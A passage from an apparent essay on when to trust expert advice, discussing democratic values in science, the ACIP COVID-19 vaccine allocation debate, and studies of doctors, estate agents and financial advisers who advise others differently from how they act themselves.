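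DiMarco writes about when people should believe scientists, but the proposal suits advice at least as well. If people partly form their preferences while answering, a single round of questions may record a first reaction that they would revise after more thought. A second round lets them see what their answers imply, object to those implications, and add outcomes that the experts forgot.

Alonso-Coello and colleagues planned something close to this for the second stage of their study. After the interviews, they would hold small group discussions, with patients and doctors in separate groups. Each participant would see their own answers next to the overall results. The facilitator would ask whether a person's trade-off agreed with how they had separately rated strokes and bleeds, and which exercise came closer to their real values. The researchers also planned to group people with similar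 preferences so that they would feel free to speak. The discussions were meant to explain people's preferences, and doctors and patients would not have met each other. A fully cooperative version would need them to meet, so that a patient could tell a doctor directly if the list of outcomes was missing something.

The danger is that the adviser may steer the recipient. A doctor who keeps discussing a patient's values until she agrees to the treatment may have changed her goal without ever learning what it was. DiMarco suggests that trustworthiness sometimes requires "strong objectivity", an idea from feminist philosophy of science that researchers should examine their own assumptions as critically as their data, starting from the experience of people with less power. This would help prevent steering if it led doctors to revise their own list of outcomes. A simpler check is to write down the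 patient's threshold before and after the conversation. If nearly all of a doctor's patients move towards the doctor's view, and the doctor never changes a recommendation because of what they say, doctor and patients are probably not refining their values together.

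## Whose goals count when the public is divided

A doctor can recommend a blood thinner to a patient who dreads strokes and advise against it for one who dreads bleeding. A committee that advises a whole country often has to give everyone the same advice. It must recommend one safety limit for a pesticide, or one order for giving out a scarce vaccine, even though some people will want a different one. It could go by its members' own values, by the public majority's, or by values that everyone could accept in principle. Philosophers disagree about which would give people reason to trust the advice.

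### Why openness and matched values fall short

In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder asks when a layperson can reasonably act on a scientific finding that depends partly on values. His main example is the Global Burden of Disease study, which in 1996 attributed 10.5 percent of the world's disease burden to psychiatric conditions. The researchers counted health lost in the middle years of life as worse than health lost in infancy or old age, and gave less weight to losses far in the future. Both choices raise the figure for conditions like depression, which often begin in adulthood and disable people soon afterwards. Without these choices, the psychiatric share falls to 5.6 percent.

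One remedy is for scientists to disclose their value choices. Schroeder replies that disclosure helps only readers who can work out what the result would have been under different choices. If a researcher counts non-consensual kissing as sexual assault, a reader who disagrees may be able to subtract those cases. But Schroeder found more than ten value choices that made a real difference to the disease study, and their effects interact. A list of those choices would do little more than warn most readers that the results depend on them.

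A reader could instead rely on scientists who share her values, as an environmentalist might reasonably rely on research from the Environmental Defense Fund. But most research doesn't come from organisations with such a clear outlook, and few people have the time or training to check the values behind each study. Schroeder also worries that if the method worked, environmentalists and industry would each have their own science, and each side could dismiss the other's findings as the product of different values. In his view, most such disagreements come from bad science.

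### Using the public's values

Schroeder proposes that scientists base their headline results on democratic values, meaning the values of the public or its representatives. In an appendix, they could add a second analysis based on their own values or anyone else's. Readers would then know, without studying the methods, that the headline results combine the facts with the public's values. An environmentalist and an industrialist who both did the work properly would reach the same headline results.

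Under Schroeder's proposal, scientific societies would do most of the research into what the public values, through opinion surveys or citizens' deliberations. They would correct for values that depend on false beliefs and exclude some values, such as racist ones. Where opinion falls into two camps, Schroeder suggests that there may be two democratic values. A scientific report can then give a result for each camp. But the proposal is least definite about advice when the public is most divided, because a committee with a single supply of vaccine, for example, can't make two recommendations.

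Schroeder tests his proposal with the example of Sally, who is far more cautious about her health than most people. A study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe. Schroeder thinks that Sally should accept this finding as a basis for policy, so the government may permit the pesticide, but that she may reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. She would need to know whether the pesticide also meets her own, stricter standard of safety.

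That is a large concession, because advice to the public is often about what individuals should do themselves, such as having an injection or staying at home. On Schroeder's own account, the majority's values can justify offering the injection to everyone without giving someone like Sally a reason to have it.

### A fixed high standard of evidence

The philosopher Stephen John would have scientists publicly assert only what they have established to a very high standard, which would avoid the question of whose values to use. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, compare this with using democratic values, taking as an example the claim that an insecticide depletes wild bees. Someone who thinks losing the bees would be a catastrophe might accept the claim at 90 percent certainty, while someone more worried about lower harvests might want near certainty. If scientists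 assert the claim only when they are almost sure of it, both people can accept it without having to look into the scientists' values.

A drawback of John's rule is that scientists would often have to keep quiet. Most people would avoid a substance that was 70 percent likely to be a serious carcinogen, but scientists couldn't officially tell them about it. John suggests scientists could pass on such findings through unofficial channels, but admits this would be complicated. Boulicault and Schroeder expect people would confuse the official and unofficial statements.

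Under John's rule, people know how much evidence scientists required, but not whether the public would have wanted that much. Under Schroeder's, they know that the standard reflects the public's values, but someone with unusual values would have to read the study closely to find out what the standard was. John's rule takes little effort to apply and works the same way everywhere. Schroeder's can be adapted to what is at stake, but somebody has to decide which public counts and then measure its values.

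Boulicault and Schroeder suggest combining John's rule with democratic values. Research with little practical importance, such as the discovery of another moon of Jupiter, would follow John's rule, and research on lethal toxins would follow democratic values. For cases in between, they think it is more important that scientists all use the same dividing line than where that line falls.

A high standard of evidence is less useful for recommendations than for factual claims. A committee can use it to decide when to assert that a vaccine prevents deaths, but not whether a teacher or a retired person should get the first dose. Waiting for certainty also has consequences, because nobody gets the vaccine while the committee waits.

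### Citizens who lose the vote

Schroeder thinks that even people who disagree with democratic values are connected to them, because their own values went into the process that produced them. *Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* uses Bennett's idea of recommendation trust to argue that this connection isn't enough to secure trust. If one side's values win, the other side has good reason to think that the resulting advice doesn't serve its interests.

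The paper's main example is wolf management around Yellowstone National Park. Many hunters and ranchers see wolves as rivals for elk and a danger to cattle, while wolf watchers value them as individual animals. In 2021 Montana's elected legislature ordered a reduction in the wolf population, but not below the number needed to support 15 breeding pairs. A commission appointed by the elected governor took this to mean about 150 wolves, and allowed neck snares, bait and some hunting at night. State ecologists supplied the population models, which arguably overestimated the number of wolves. The commission took public comments in person and online. People on both sides of the dispute have reported threats.

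The example shows that elections and public hearings don't always produce trust. It is weaker evidence against measuring the public's values directly. Voters choose a legislature on many issues at once, so Montanans as a whole may not have wanted what the legislature ordered. Millions of people from elsewhere also visit the park, and it isn't obvious that only Montanans' values should count.

Schroeder argues that most citizens who are outvoted on one issue win on others. He takes complaints more seriously from people who lose nearly every time, often because they belong to a group that society has long mistreated. He would sometimes give such a group's values more weight than its size alone would justify. Its members could also look for a secondary analysis by scientists who share their outlook.

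*Democratic Values Do Not Secure Trust* raises the case of the National Bison Range in Montana, which the federal government created in 1908 on land it took from the Flathead Reservation. Government ecologists advised on the herd, and Congress and the public had a say. Yet the government kept the tribes out of managing the range for most of the next century, although the tribes say their ancestors helped save the bison. The paper points out that Schroeder doesn't explain how to give a minority extra weight, or why the majority would agree to it.

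Much of this dispute arises because "trust" can mean either accepting a policy or believing that it serves your goals. A fair process can give outvoted people a reason to put up with a policy, and perhaps to obey it, and Schroeder's argument is fairly convincing for trust in this sense. But a fair process doesn't show that the policy serves their goals, which is what Bennett's condition requires. To judge that, they need to know, just as Sally needs to, what the advice would have been if it had been based on their own values.

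### When the adviser rejects the public's values

Using democratic values may also require scientists to present headline results based on values they think are wrong. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder imagines an education researcher who asks members of the public how to measure pupils' progress. They agree on literacy and numeracy, but the researcher thinks it is a serious mistake to leave out social and emotional development.

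Schroeder thinks the researcher must go along with the public, because handing over a decision means nothing if the researcher takes it back whenever they disagree. He also rejects a rule that would let scientists ignore the public when it makes a very serious moral mistake. Scientists would disagree about which mistakes were serious, so their own values would again affect the results. The rule might also require a famous team to reject a value judgement that an obscure team should accept, because a mistake does more harm in influential research.

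Schroeder allows one exception. If the public wants researchers studying a drug's side effects to believe white patients' reports of pain and question those of black patients, he says the researchers must refuse. The majority has authority only because democracy treats citizens as equals, he argues, so it has no authority to decide that some of them count for less. The same reasoning excludes sexist and homophobic values.

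The exception is narrow. Schroeder accepts that giving little weight to animal welfare may be a grave moral error, but that view doesn't conflict with equality among citizens, so a scientist committed to democratic values would have to work with it. A Montana ecologist who cared about individual wolves would have to put that concern in the appendix. The exception may also be hard to apply. Schroeder expects people to agree more easily on whether a motive is racist than on whether a policy is, but his critics reply that people who favour a discriminatory policy usually give another reason for it, such as public safety.

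### Values that anyone could accept

Badano argues in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* that advisers to governments should start from *public reasons* rather than from what citizens actually want. Public reasons are ones that people with very different beliefs could accept, so long as they see each other as free and equal and want fair terms for living together. The idea comes from John Rawls, who held that important political decisions should rest on such reasons because people in a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live.

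Badano would have advisers use only values that do not depend on a particular religion or philosophy of life, that treat citizens as free and equal, and that give basic rights and opportunities priority over the general good. An adviser reviewing genetically modified crops should therefore ignore the view that such crops pervert the natural order, but may consider whether they would give a few companies too much power over farming.

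The last requirement can affect how advisers interpret statistics. In one set of data on American science and engineering faculty, universities had kept 41 percent of the women and 47.2 percent of the men. By convention, researchers treat a difference as real if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time. That probability was 4.7 percent by one standard test and 5 percent by another. Badano would have advisers count the difference as real, because missing a barrier to women's careers would harm equal opportunity, while a false alarm would mainly cost money.

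Badano criticizes democratic values by adapting an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Quong. Badano suggests that once Schroeder has excluded unacceptable values, the exclusions themselves make the remaining ones legitimate, so asking the public adds nothing. But asking the public does seem to add something. Excluding racism doesn't settle whether schools should measure literacy alone or social development as well, and asking the public could. Badano also points out that even reasonable people rarely agree, so scientists would end up using the values of only part of the population. This objection is better, but public reason has a similar problem. It permits many conceptions of justice, from strongly egalitarian to fairly conservative, and someone still has to choose among them.

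Badano would leave this choice to the elected politicians when an adviser works closely with one government, so long as the politicians' values meet the three requirements. Members of a committee that publishes reports for any government to use could choose for themselves. A citizen with a different conception of justice would be in much the same position as Sally. She could see that the advice rested on respectable values but still have no reason to think it served her own.

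### Who should be vaccinated after health workers

In late 2020 the American vaccine committee ACIP had to advise who should get the first COVID-19 vaccines. Few disputed that health workers should come first, and the committee put care home residents alongside them. It then had to choose among 87 million other essential workers, more than 100 million adults with high-risk medical conditions, and 53 million people aged 65 and over.

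The committee wanted to reduce illness and death, keep society and the economy running, and distribute the vaccine fairly. McClung, Chamberland and colleagues (2020) set out its principles in *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Ethical Principles for Allocating Initial Supplies*: maximise benefits and minimise harms, promote justice, mitigate health inequities, and be transparent. They didn't rank these principles, and they warned that choosing between groups can be hard when a programme hasn't ranked its goals.

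On 23 November, the day that report appeared, the committee's working group proposed vaccinating essential workers before people over 65. Dooling (2020) presented the group's ratings in *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*.

| | Essential workers | Adults with high-risk conditions | Adults 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +++ | +++ | +++ |
| Implementation | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Ethics: benefits and harms | +++ | ++ | +++ |
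| Ethics: justice | +++ | ++ | ++ |
| Ethics: health inequities | +++ | + | + |
| Ethics overall | +++ | + | + |

Older people scored at least as well as essential workers on science and implementation, so the proposal depended on ethics. They scored low on inequities mainly because racial and ethnic minorities make up a smaller share of people over 65 than of the whole population. Minorities were over-represented in many essential industries, and about a quarter of essential workers lived in low-income families.

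Oddly, older people received an overall mark of one for ethics, although they scored three, two and one on the separate principles, which averages two. The working group didn't say that it added up the marks, but adding those for science, implementation and ethics overall gives essential workers eight and older people seven. If older people had received their average of two for ethics, the two groups would have tied.

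### What the models found

The equal marks for science also involved a value judgement. Modellers had compared the effects of vaccinating each group next after health workers. If the vaccine prevented infection, starting with the over-65s would prevent about 0.5 to 2 percent more deaths than starting with either of the other groups, while starting with one of the other groups would prevent about 1 to 3 percent more infections. If the vaccine prevented illness but not infection, starting with the over-65s would prevent about 2 to 6.5 percent more deaths. The working group described the differences between the strategies as "minimal".

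Whether the differences were minimal depends on how many lives a percentage stands for and what the committee would get in return. For every 100,000 deaths at stake, the range is 500 to 6,500 lives. Suppose that one infection in 200 is fatal, so that 100,000 deaths go with 20 million infections. With a vaccine that stops infection, the largest differences are then 2,000 deaths and 600,000 infections. Someone who favoured starting with workers on health grounds alone would have to think preventing 300 infections at least as important as preventing one death. That isn't absurd, since some infections cause lasting illness, which the models left out. But people could reasonably disagree about this trade-off, and giving both groups three marks for science hid it.

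If the vaccine prevented illness but not infection, no reduction in infections would offset the extra deaths. The argument for workers would then have to rest on keeping society running and on fairness. In November nobody yet knew whether the vaccine also prevented infection.

The argument from fairness also needed more care, because a group with fewer minority members can still contain more minority members who are likely to die. The death rates the committee saw in December show how this can happen.

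| Age | COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, to mid-December 2020 |
|---|---|
| 30–39 | 6.3 |
| 40–49 | 15.7 |
| 50–64 | 50.6 |
| 65–74 | 143.5 |
| 75–84 | 366.2 |
| 85 and over | 1,118.3 |

ACIP's principle of mitigating health inequities could mean reducing minority deaths or giving minorities a larger share of the doses, and these goals can favor different groups. For example, a million workers aged 50 to 64 might include 400,000 members of minorities, and a million people aged 75 to 84 might include 200,000. If everyone faced the death rate for their age, about 200 of the minority workers and about 730 of the older minority members would die. A committee that wanted to reduce minority deaths might therefore start with the older group, while one that wanted to give minorities a larger share of the doses would start with the workers.

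The calculation leaves out some points in the workers' favour. Workers meet more people, so they may be more likely to catch the virus and infect others at work and at home. The death rates for the oldest groups also include care home residents, who were already due to receive the vaccine in the first phase.

### The December compromise

On 20 December the working group proposed a different plan. Dooling's second presentation, *Phased Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2020), showed the phases in two columns, one for preventing illness and death and one for keeping society running. People aged 75 and over would be vaccinated next, together with 30 million "frontline" essential workers, such as police officers, teachers, farm workers and grocery staff. People aged 65 to 74 would wait for the following phase, along with the remaining essential workers and younger adults with high-risk conditions.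 The committee approved the plan by 13 votes to 1 (Dooling, Marin and colleagues, 2020, *The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices' Updated Interim Recommendation for Allocation*).

The minutes, published as ACIP's *Summary Report* (2020), show members weighing these goals differently. Keipp Talbot said her teenage son drank a gallon of milk a day, and someone had to keep producing it, processing it and getting it to the shops. Grace Lee said the pandemic had reached a different stage from a month or two earlier. She was very worried about hospitals running out of capacity, which would cause more deaths. That was a new reason to protect the people most likely to need a hospital bed, and it didn't require anyone to change their goals.

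Peter Szilagyi said he had favoured essential workers partly because so many belonged to minorities, and asked whether this was also true of frontline workers. Dooling answered that frontline workers' racial makeup was closer to the whole population's, and that minorities were over-represented among the other essential workers, whom the plan put in the later phase. The compromise therefore weakened one of the main reasons for putting workers first. Frontline workers were still more diverse than the over-75s, and their exposure at work was still a reason to give them priority. In 239 meat and poultry plants, for instance, outbreaks in April and May had infected 16,233 workers and killed 86.

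Henry Bernstein wanted to include everyone over 65, arguing that people aged 65 to 74 faced very similar risks to those over 75. He was roughly right about infections and about the chance of dying once in hospital. But Dooling and colleagues report 719 deaths per 100,000 people over 75 and 188 per 100,000 aged 65 to 74, so the older group was nearly four times as likely to die. Someone who wanted to save the most lives had good reason to start at 75, but less reason to put a healthy 35-year-old teacher ahead of a 70-year-old, whose age group had a death rate more than 20 times as high.

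The committee made people aged 65 to 74 wait mainly because supply was limited. Officials expected enough vaccine for 100 million people by the end of February. The first two phases covered 73 million, and adding those aged 65 to 74 would have brought the total to 101 million, so that group would wait only a few weeks if all went well. Bernstein took the forecast to mean 100 million *doses*, enough for 50 million people, and noted that only about 300,000 of the 2.9 million doses delivered so far had been given. On his reading, supplies would run out before the committee's next phase was complete. Members with exactly the same goals could therefore have disagreed about the plan because they expected the wait to be shorter or longer.

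### What the public wanted

According to the minutes, the working group drew on focus groups with hundreds of people, population surveys and public comments to understand public values. Its presentations cited polls by outside firms. In August 2020 the Harris Poll asked 1,399 American adults which groups should receive priority and let them choose several.

| Group | Share who would give it priority |
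|---|---|
| Health care workers | 73% |
| People aged 55 and over | 71% |
| People with weakened immune systems | 68% |
| Essential workers | 60% |
| Fire, rescue and police | 56% |
| Teachers | 44% |

The working group presented this as support for all its proposed groups, which is fair. But the committee had to decide who should wait, and the poll offers a little evidence on that too. At least 31 percent must have chosen both older people and essential workers, since 71 and 60 add up to 131. More people chose only older people than chose only essential workers, which is the opposite of the order the working group proposed in November. The gap was 11 percentage points, whether the split was 40 percent to 29, 11 percent to none, or somewhere in between.

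Polls from December don't clearly show whether the public ranked older people or essential workers first. In the committee's summary, 73 to 82 percent of respondents supported priority for people over 65, and 68 to 87 percent supported it for essential workers such as police officers and teachers. These ranges overlap, and they combine polls that asked about different occupations. Support for teachers looks much higher than in August, but that could reflect a change in the question as easily as a change in opinion.

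Like the ratings in the 68-country survey of attitudes to scientists, these answers don't measure trade-offs, such as how many infections among workers would matter as much as one death. The answers may also have depended on factual beliefs, such as how much more dangerous the virus was for older people. Schroeder would want to correct for any mistakes in those beliefs before calling the answers democratic values. A discrete-choice experiment that first gave people the death rates and the modelled results could have dealt with both problems.

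The polls give some reason to think the November proposal departed from what the public wanted, because it put all essential workers ahead of a group that more people had singled out. They don't show such a gap for the December plan, which gave the next doses to the oldest people and some essential workers. Most respondents wanted both groups to have priority, and so did most of the committee. The public may have been as divided as the committee's members about whether teachers should be vaccinated before 70-year-olds, but ACIP cited no poll in which people had to choose.

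## Comparing advice with what experts do themselves

Most people have no committee minutes to read, but they can ask an adviser, "What would you do?" This tests whether advisers would follow their own advice if they had to live with the results. If they wouldn't, they may have a different goal when they advise others, such as earning a fee or avoiding complaints. Or they may want the same thing in both cases but think differently about someone else's problem than about their own.

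The question "what would you do if you were me?", which Medical Xpress (2011) contrasts with "What should I do?", is also ambiguous because it isn't obvious how much of "me" the doctor should imagine. She might picture having the patient's tumour while keeping her own job, family and fears, or she might picture the patient's whole life, which is much closer to what Bennett's condition requires. Researchers have mostly asked doctors to imagine only the illness.

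### Doctors choosing for themselves and for patients

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) randomly assigned US primary care doctors either to choose a treatment for themselves or to recommend one to a patient. Each doctor answered only one version, so none of them could adjust one answer to match the other.

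In one scenario, the patient has colon cancer and must choose between two operations. Both cure 80 of 100 patients without complications. With operation A, another 4 survive with a colostomy, chronic diarrhoea, a bowel obstruction that comes and goes, or an infected wound, and 16 die. With operation B, the other 20 all die. Operation A therefore saves four more lives, but those four patients have complications, so someone who prefers B should think that these complications are, on average, worse than death.

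In the other scenario, the patient has a new strain of avian flu. Without treatment, 10 of 100 patients die and 30 go to hospital for about a week. A new treatment halves both figures, but it kills 1 patient in 100 and permanently paralyses 4, usually in the legs. Overall, treating 100 patients prevents 4 deaths and 15 hospital stays but causes 4 cases of paralysis.

| Scenario | Doctors surveyed | Replies | Chose the option with more deaths for themselves | Recommended it to a patient |
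|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer | 500 | 242 (48%) | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Avian flu | 1,600 | 698 (44%) | 62.9% | 48.5% |

The gap is about 13 percentage points for cancer and 14 for flu. With so few replies, the true gap for cancer could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points. Over half the doctors didn't reply, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. But the versions were assigned at random, so the gap probably reflects the difference between choosing for oneself and advising others.

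A similar experiment with surgeons found a smaller gap. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?* (2015), 254 of the 790 members of a surgical research group reviewed 21 fictional hand, wrist and arm cases in which surgery was optional. Half chose for themselves, and half advised a patient of their own age and sex. On average, those advising patients recommended surgery in 44.2 percent of cases, while those deciding for themselves chose it in 38.5 percent, a difference of about one case in 21. Those deciding for themselves were also slightly more confident.

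A patient's choice of surgeon would matter more than this gap. A surgeon one standard deviation above the average would recommend operating in about 12 of the 21 cases, and a surgeon one standard deviation below it would do so in about 6. The title of another study, *Oncologists vary in their willingness to undertake anti-cancer therapies*, describes the same problem in cancer care. A patient who asks one doctor "What would you do?" learns about that doctor's views, and another doctor might answer differently.

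Doctors sometimes recommend less treatment than they would accept themselves. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, 7 percent of physicians would accept an intensive therapy with a 1 percent chance of benefit, but only 3 percent would recommend it to patients. Among healthy laypeople, 10 percent would accept it and 21 percent would recommend it.

### Which choice is the better guide

The cancer scenario gives a good reason to doubt that doctors' choices for themselves reveal the best treatment. In *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?*, Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006) gave the same choice of operations to 87 volunteers, mostly laypeople, from a university office building and a medical centre cafeteria. In a pilot study, 90 percent of people had said that living with each of the complications was better than dying. For anyone with that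 view, operation A is better, yet 51 percent of the volunteers chose B.

Nearly everyone who explained choosing B said they wanted to avoid complications. In a later version, people first had to say whether they would prefer each complication to death, and 49 percent still chose B. Amsterlaw and colleagues conclude that fear of complications leads people to ignore important differences between treatments. A doctor who says "I'd have operation B" may be making the same mistake, and the operation she recommends to a patient may fit her own values better than the one she would choose for herself.

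The flu scenario is harder to interpret, because some people sincerely think permanent paralysis is worse than death. But people also tend to prefer a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller one from acting, which psychologists call omission bias. Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006), in *A matter of perspective*, tested whether this changes when people decide for others by asking them to imagine being a patient, a doctor, a medical director or a parent. People chose differently for others than for themselves. A doctor who would refuse the flu treatment personally but recommend it to patients may simply be less prone to omission bias when advising.

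Advising can distort judgement too. Gupta (2011), a physician, suggests in *What Would You Do, Doc?* that doctors may choose more candidly for themselves because they don't have to explain the choice to anyone. A doctor who expects to defend a recommendation may prefer the option with fewer deaths because it is easier to defend. *Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* offers a similar explanation for why doctors choose more palliative care at the end of life for themselves than for their patients. Social norms, the workplace and the patient's family influence what doctors do for patients, and doctors may feel free of these pressures when deciding for themselves. If so, their advice is partly meant to satisfy people other than the patient.

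The experiments can't show how much each explanation contributes. The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* quotes Ubel and his co-authors as saying that the best choice in both scenarios is "debatable". A patient choosing between the two cancer operations would do better to ask herself whether she would rather live with a colostomy, or any of the other complications, than die. If so, she should choose A, whatever her doctor would choose.

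Asking doctors what they would do themselves can still be useful. In interviews for *Patient and general practitioner attitudes to taking medication to prevent cardiovascular disease*, one general practitioner would prescribe preventive drugs to patients at a risk of only 3 percent, but said, "If it is for prevention, I would not take any medication." Another also would not take the drugs, but would prescribe them only at a risk above 30 percent. Both would give patients the same answer, but only the first doctor's patients would be surprised by it, and they would have good reason to ask him why he starts treatment so early. Several other doctors dodged the question.

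### Estate agents selling their own homes

Unlike Ubel's doctors, who gained nothing from either answer, estate agents have money at stake in the advice they give. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) studied about 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 of agents' own homes. After adjusting for recorded differences between the houses, such as location and condition, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than clients' homes.

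The usual commission explains why an agent might hurry a client. A seller pays 6 percent of the sale price, which the two sides' agents split equally, and each agent gives about half of their share to their firm. This leaves the seller's agent with 1.5 percent of the price, according to NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* If the house sells for an extra $10,000, the agent earns only $150 of it, while the seller keeps $9,400.

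Suppose that waiting ten more days for a better offer would cost the agent $300 in time and advertising, and cost the seller $1,000 in mortgage payments and inconvenience. The agent gains from waiting only if the price rises by more than $20,000, since the agent's 1.5 percent share of $20,000 is $300. The seller gains if the price rises by more than about $1,060. For any increase between these amounts, the seller should wait, but the agent earns more by advising the seller to accept the current offer. An agent who owned the house would bear both costs but keep nearly all of the extra money, and so would wait for any increase above about $1,400.

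The size of the price difference fits this explanation, since 3.7 percent of a $300,000 house is $11,100, well inside the range where agent and client disagree. But agents' houses may also have attractions that the listings don't record, or agents may be in less of a hurry to move. Someone who starts a job in another city next month could reasonably accept a lower price for a quick sale, and an agent who advised that would be serving the client's goal, even if the agent would have waited for a higher price.

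### Doctors giving birth

Someone receiving advice can also look at how advisers treat fellow experts. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families. Its main data covered 582,528 first births in California from 1996 to 2005, including 3,286 to physicians. Obstetricians usually earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean section than for a vaginal birth, and most mothers can't judge during labour whether they need a caesarean.

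Johnson and Rehavi model what an obstetrician gains and risks by recommending unnecessary surgery. Let *p* be the chance that the patient knows enough to judge the advice, *π* the extra profit from surgery, and *d* how far the patient is from needing it. An uninformed patient accepts the advice, and the obstetrician gains *π*. An informed patient refuses, and her opinion of the obstetrician falls by *d* when good advice would have raised it by *d*, a loss of 2*d*. In the simplest version of the model, recommending surgery therefore pays when

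(1 − *p*)*π* > 2*pd*, or *d* < (1 − *p*)*π*/(2*p*).

If *π* is 1 and *p* is 0.2, the obstetrician recommends surgery to patients up to 2 units short of needing it. If *p* rises to 0.8, that limit falls to 0.125 units. When surgery loses money, *π* is negative and uninformed patients get too little surgery.

The data on births fit this pattern quite well. Outside hospitals owned by health insurers, mothers who were physicians were 2.1 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, whose rate was about 29 percent. In insurer-owned hospitals, where nearly all doctors earn a salary and surgery raises the hospital's costs, the rate among other mothers was almost 5 percentage points lower than elsewhere. Physician mothers had about the same rate in both settings after adjusting for risk.

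Several findings are evidence against the idea that physicians have fewer caesareans simply because they dislike surgery more than other mothers do. Physicians were just as likely as other mothers to schedule a caesarean in advance, and the whole difference came from operations after labour had begun, when the obstetrician's advice matters most. Physicians were also more likely to have their labour induced, so they weren't avoiding medical intervention in general. In Texas, physicians in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 percentage points below non-physicians', while the rates for other physicians were only slightly lower than non-physicians'.

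Obstetricians might also treat colleagues better out of respect. Avinger, McClary and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Standard-of-Care Practices Among Physicians Who Treat Other Physicians*, interviewed 21 doctors who treat other doctors. Seventeen agreed that such patients could get privileges that others generally couldn't, but none said they changed the treatment plan. Doctors may not notice or admit such changes, so the difference between specialties in Texas is better evidence. Obstetricians acting out of respect would presumably treat colleagues in any specialty better.

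Outside the insurer-owned hospitals, physician mothers also had fewer infections and serious tears than other mothers, and their babies did at least as well. This suggests that the other mothers' extra caesareans didn't benefit their health. But fewer caesareans may not always be better, since non-physicians in the insurer-owned hospitals had fewer operations but more tears and severe bleeding.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

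Advisers who do for themselves what they recommend to others can still give bad advice, though the studies of agents and births might suggest otherwise. In a large study, *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that Canadian financial advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to, and that both groups did badly.

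Their 2018 draft gives detailed figures for 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law didn't require them to put clients' interests first. Yet the funds they bought for themselves charged an average of 2.43 percent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 percent their clients paid, which suggests they weren't recommending expensive funds just for the commission. Advisers and clients both tended to buy funds that had recently done well, and both put less than 2 percent of their money into cheap index funds. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than passive investments with similar risk.

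Linnainmaa and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that advisers bought bad funds just to persuade their clients to do the same. Advisers who left the industry no longer had clients to persuade, but they kept buying actively managed funds that were just as expensive for their type. Advisers with large portfolios of their own had the most to lose by pretending to believe in bad funds, but they invested more like their clients than other advisers did. The average adviser would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, and advisers who were only pretending would have had no reason to make worse investments than their clients.

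The clients' preferences don't explain the similarity either. When an adviser died, retired or left, most clients moved as a group to a new adviser. Before the move, 1 percent of a client's purchases coincided with the future adviser's, and afterwards the overlap rose more than fourfold.

These advisers seem to have wanted good returns for their clients but been wrong about how to get them. An adviser's own portfolio can therefore help show whether bad advice comes from incompetence or from different goals, which a track record can't do. The difference also matters for policy, because banning commissions won't improve the advice of someone who would buy the same funds without them.

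Linnainmaa and colleagues note that conflicts of interest may still be decisive for some advisers, and that other firms and countries may differ. Firms could also profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. These advisers would pass the "What would you do?" test, but whoever hired them would have a conflict of interest. The advisers in this study, however, were independent franchisees whom the firms hadn't selected in that way.

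### What a match or a mismatch shows

| What the adviser does | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the same advice in similar circumstances | The adviser believes in it | Whether the adviser is right, and whether the recipient has the same priorities |
| Follows the same advice in very different circumstances | The adviser is sincere, but may not have thought about the recipient | Whether the advice happens to suit both |
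| Does something else, and profits when others take the advice | Profit may be affecting the advice | Whether different circumstances explain the difference |
| Does something else, with nothing obvious to gain | The adviser thinks differently when advising, or fears blame | Which choice better fits the recipient's goal |
| Does something else because of different needs or tastes | The adviser may be advising by the recipient's goal | Whether the adviser has understood that goal |

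A good adviser will often recommend something they wouldn't choose for themselves. A hand surgeon with a broken wrist has unusual reasons to worry about stiff fingers, and a retired patient of the same age may not share them. A financial adviser with a secure income may sensibly keep all her savings in shares, but shares are still bad advice for a client who needs a house deposit next year, even if she can truthfully say she has done the same with her own money. A doctor who dreads bleeding can also mislead a patient who mainly fears strokes by truthfully saying, "I wouldn't take a blood thinner."

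Advisers may also have options that recipients lack. *Are doctors using more preventive medication for cardiovascular disease?* discusses why Swedish doctors' use of heart drugs might differ from other people's. Doctors may judge their own risks differently, but they can also prescribe for themselves, and being closer to the health service may make them more likely to have a problem diagnosed. A doctor may therefore take a drug because of a diagnosis that a patient doesn't share, so the patient can't tell from the doctor's prescription whether she needs the drug too.

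Advisers' actions are usually better evidence than their statements about what they would do. An adviser who wants a client to buy a fund can easily claim to own it, but will lose money by owning it if the fund is bad. The Canadian clients could see their advisers' portfolios only if the advisers chose to show them. Patients can rarely check what their doctors did, because most doctors have never had the disease they are treating.

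Asking experts what they would do themselves can be more informative if the person being advised also asks why. If Ana's oncologist says she would have the chemotherapy herself, Ana could ask whether she would still have it if she had just started her career and the treatment would keep her away from it for months.

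## What disclosure of interests and values achieves

People rarely see what their advisers choose for themselves, but advisers can tell them what might be influencing the advice. Some disclose a conflict of interest, such as a commission on the fund they recommend. Others disclose a value judgement, such as a toxicologist's view that missing a harmful chemical is worse than restricting a safe one.

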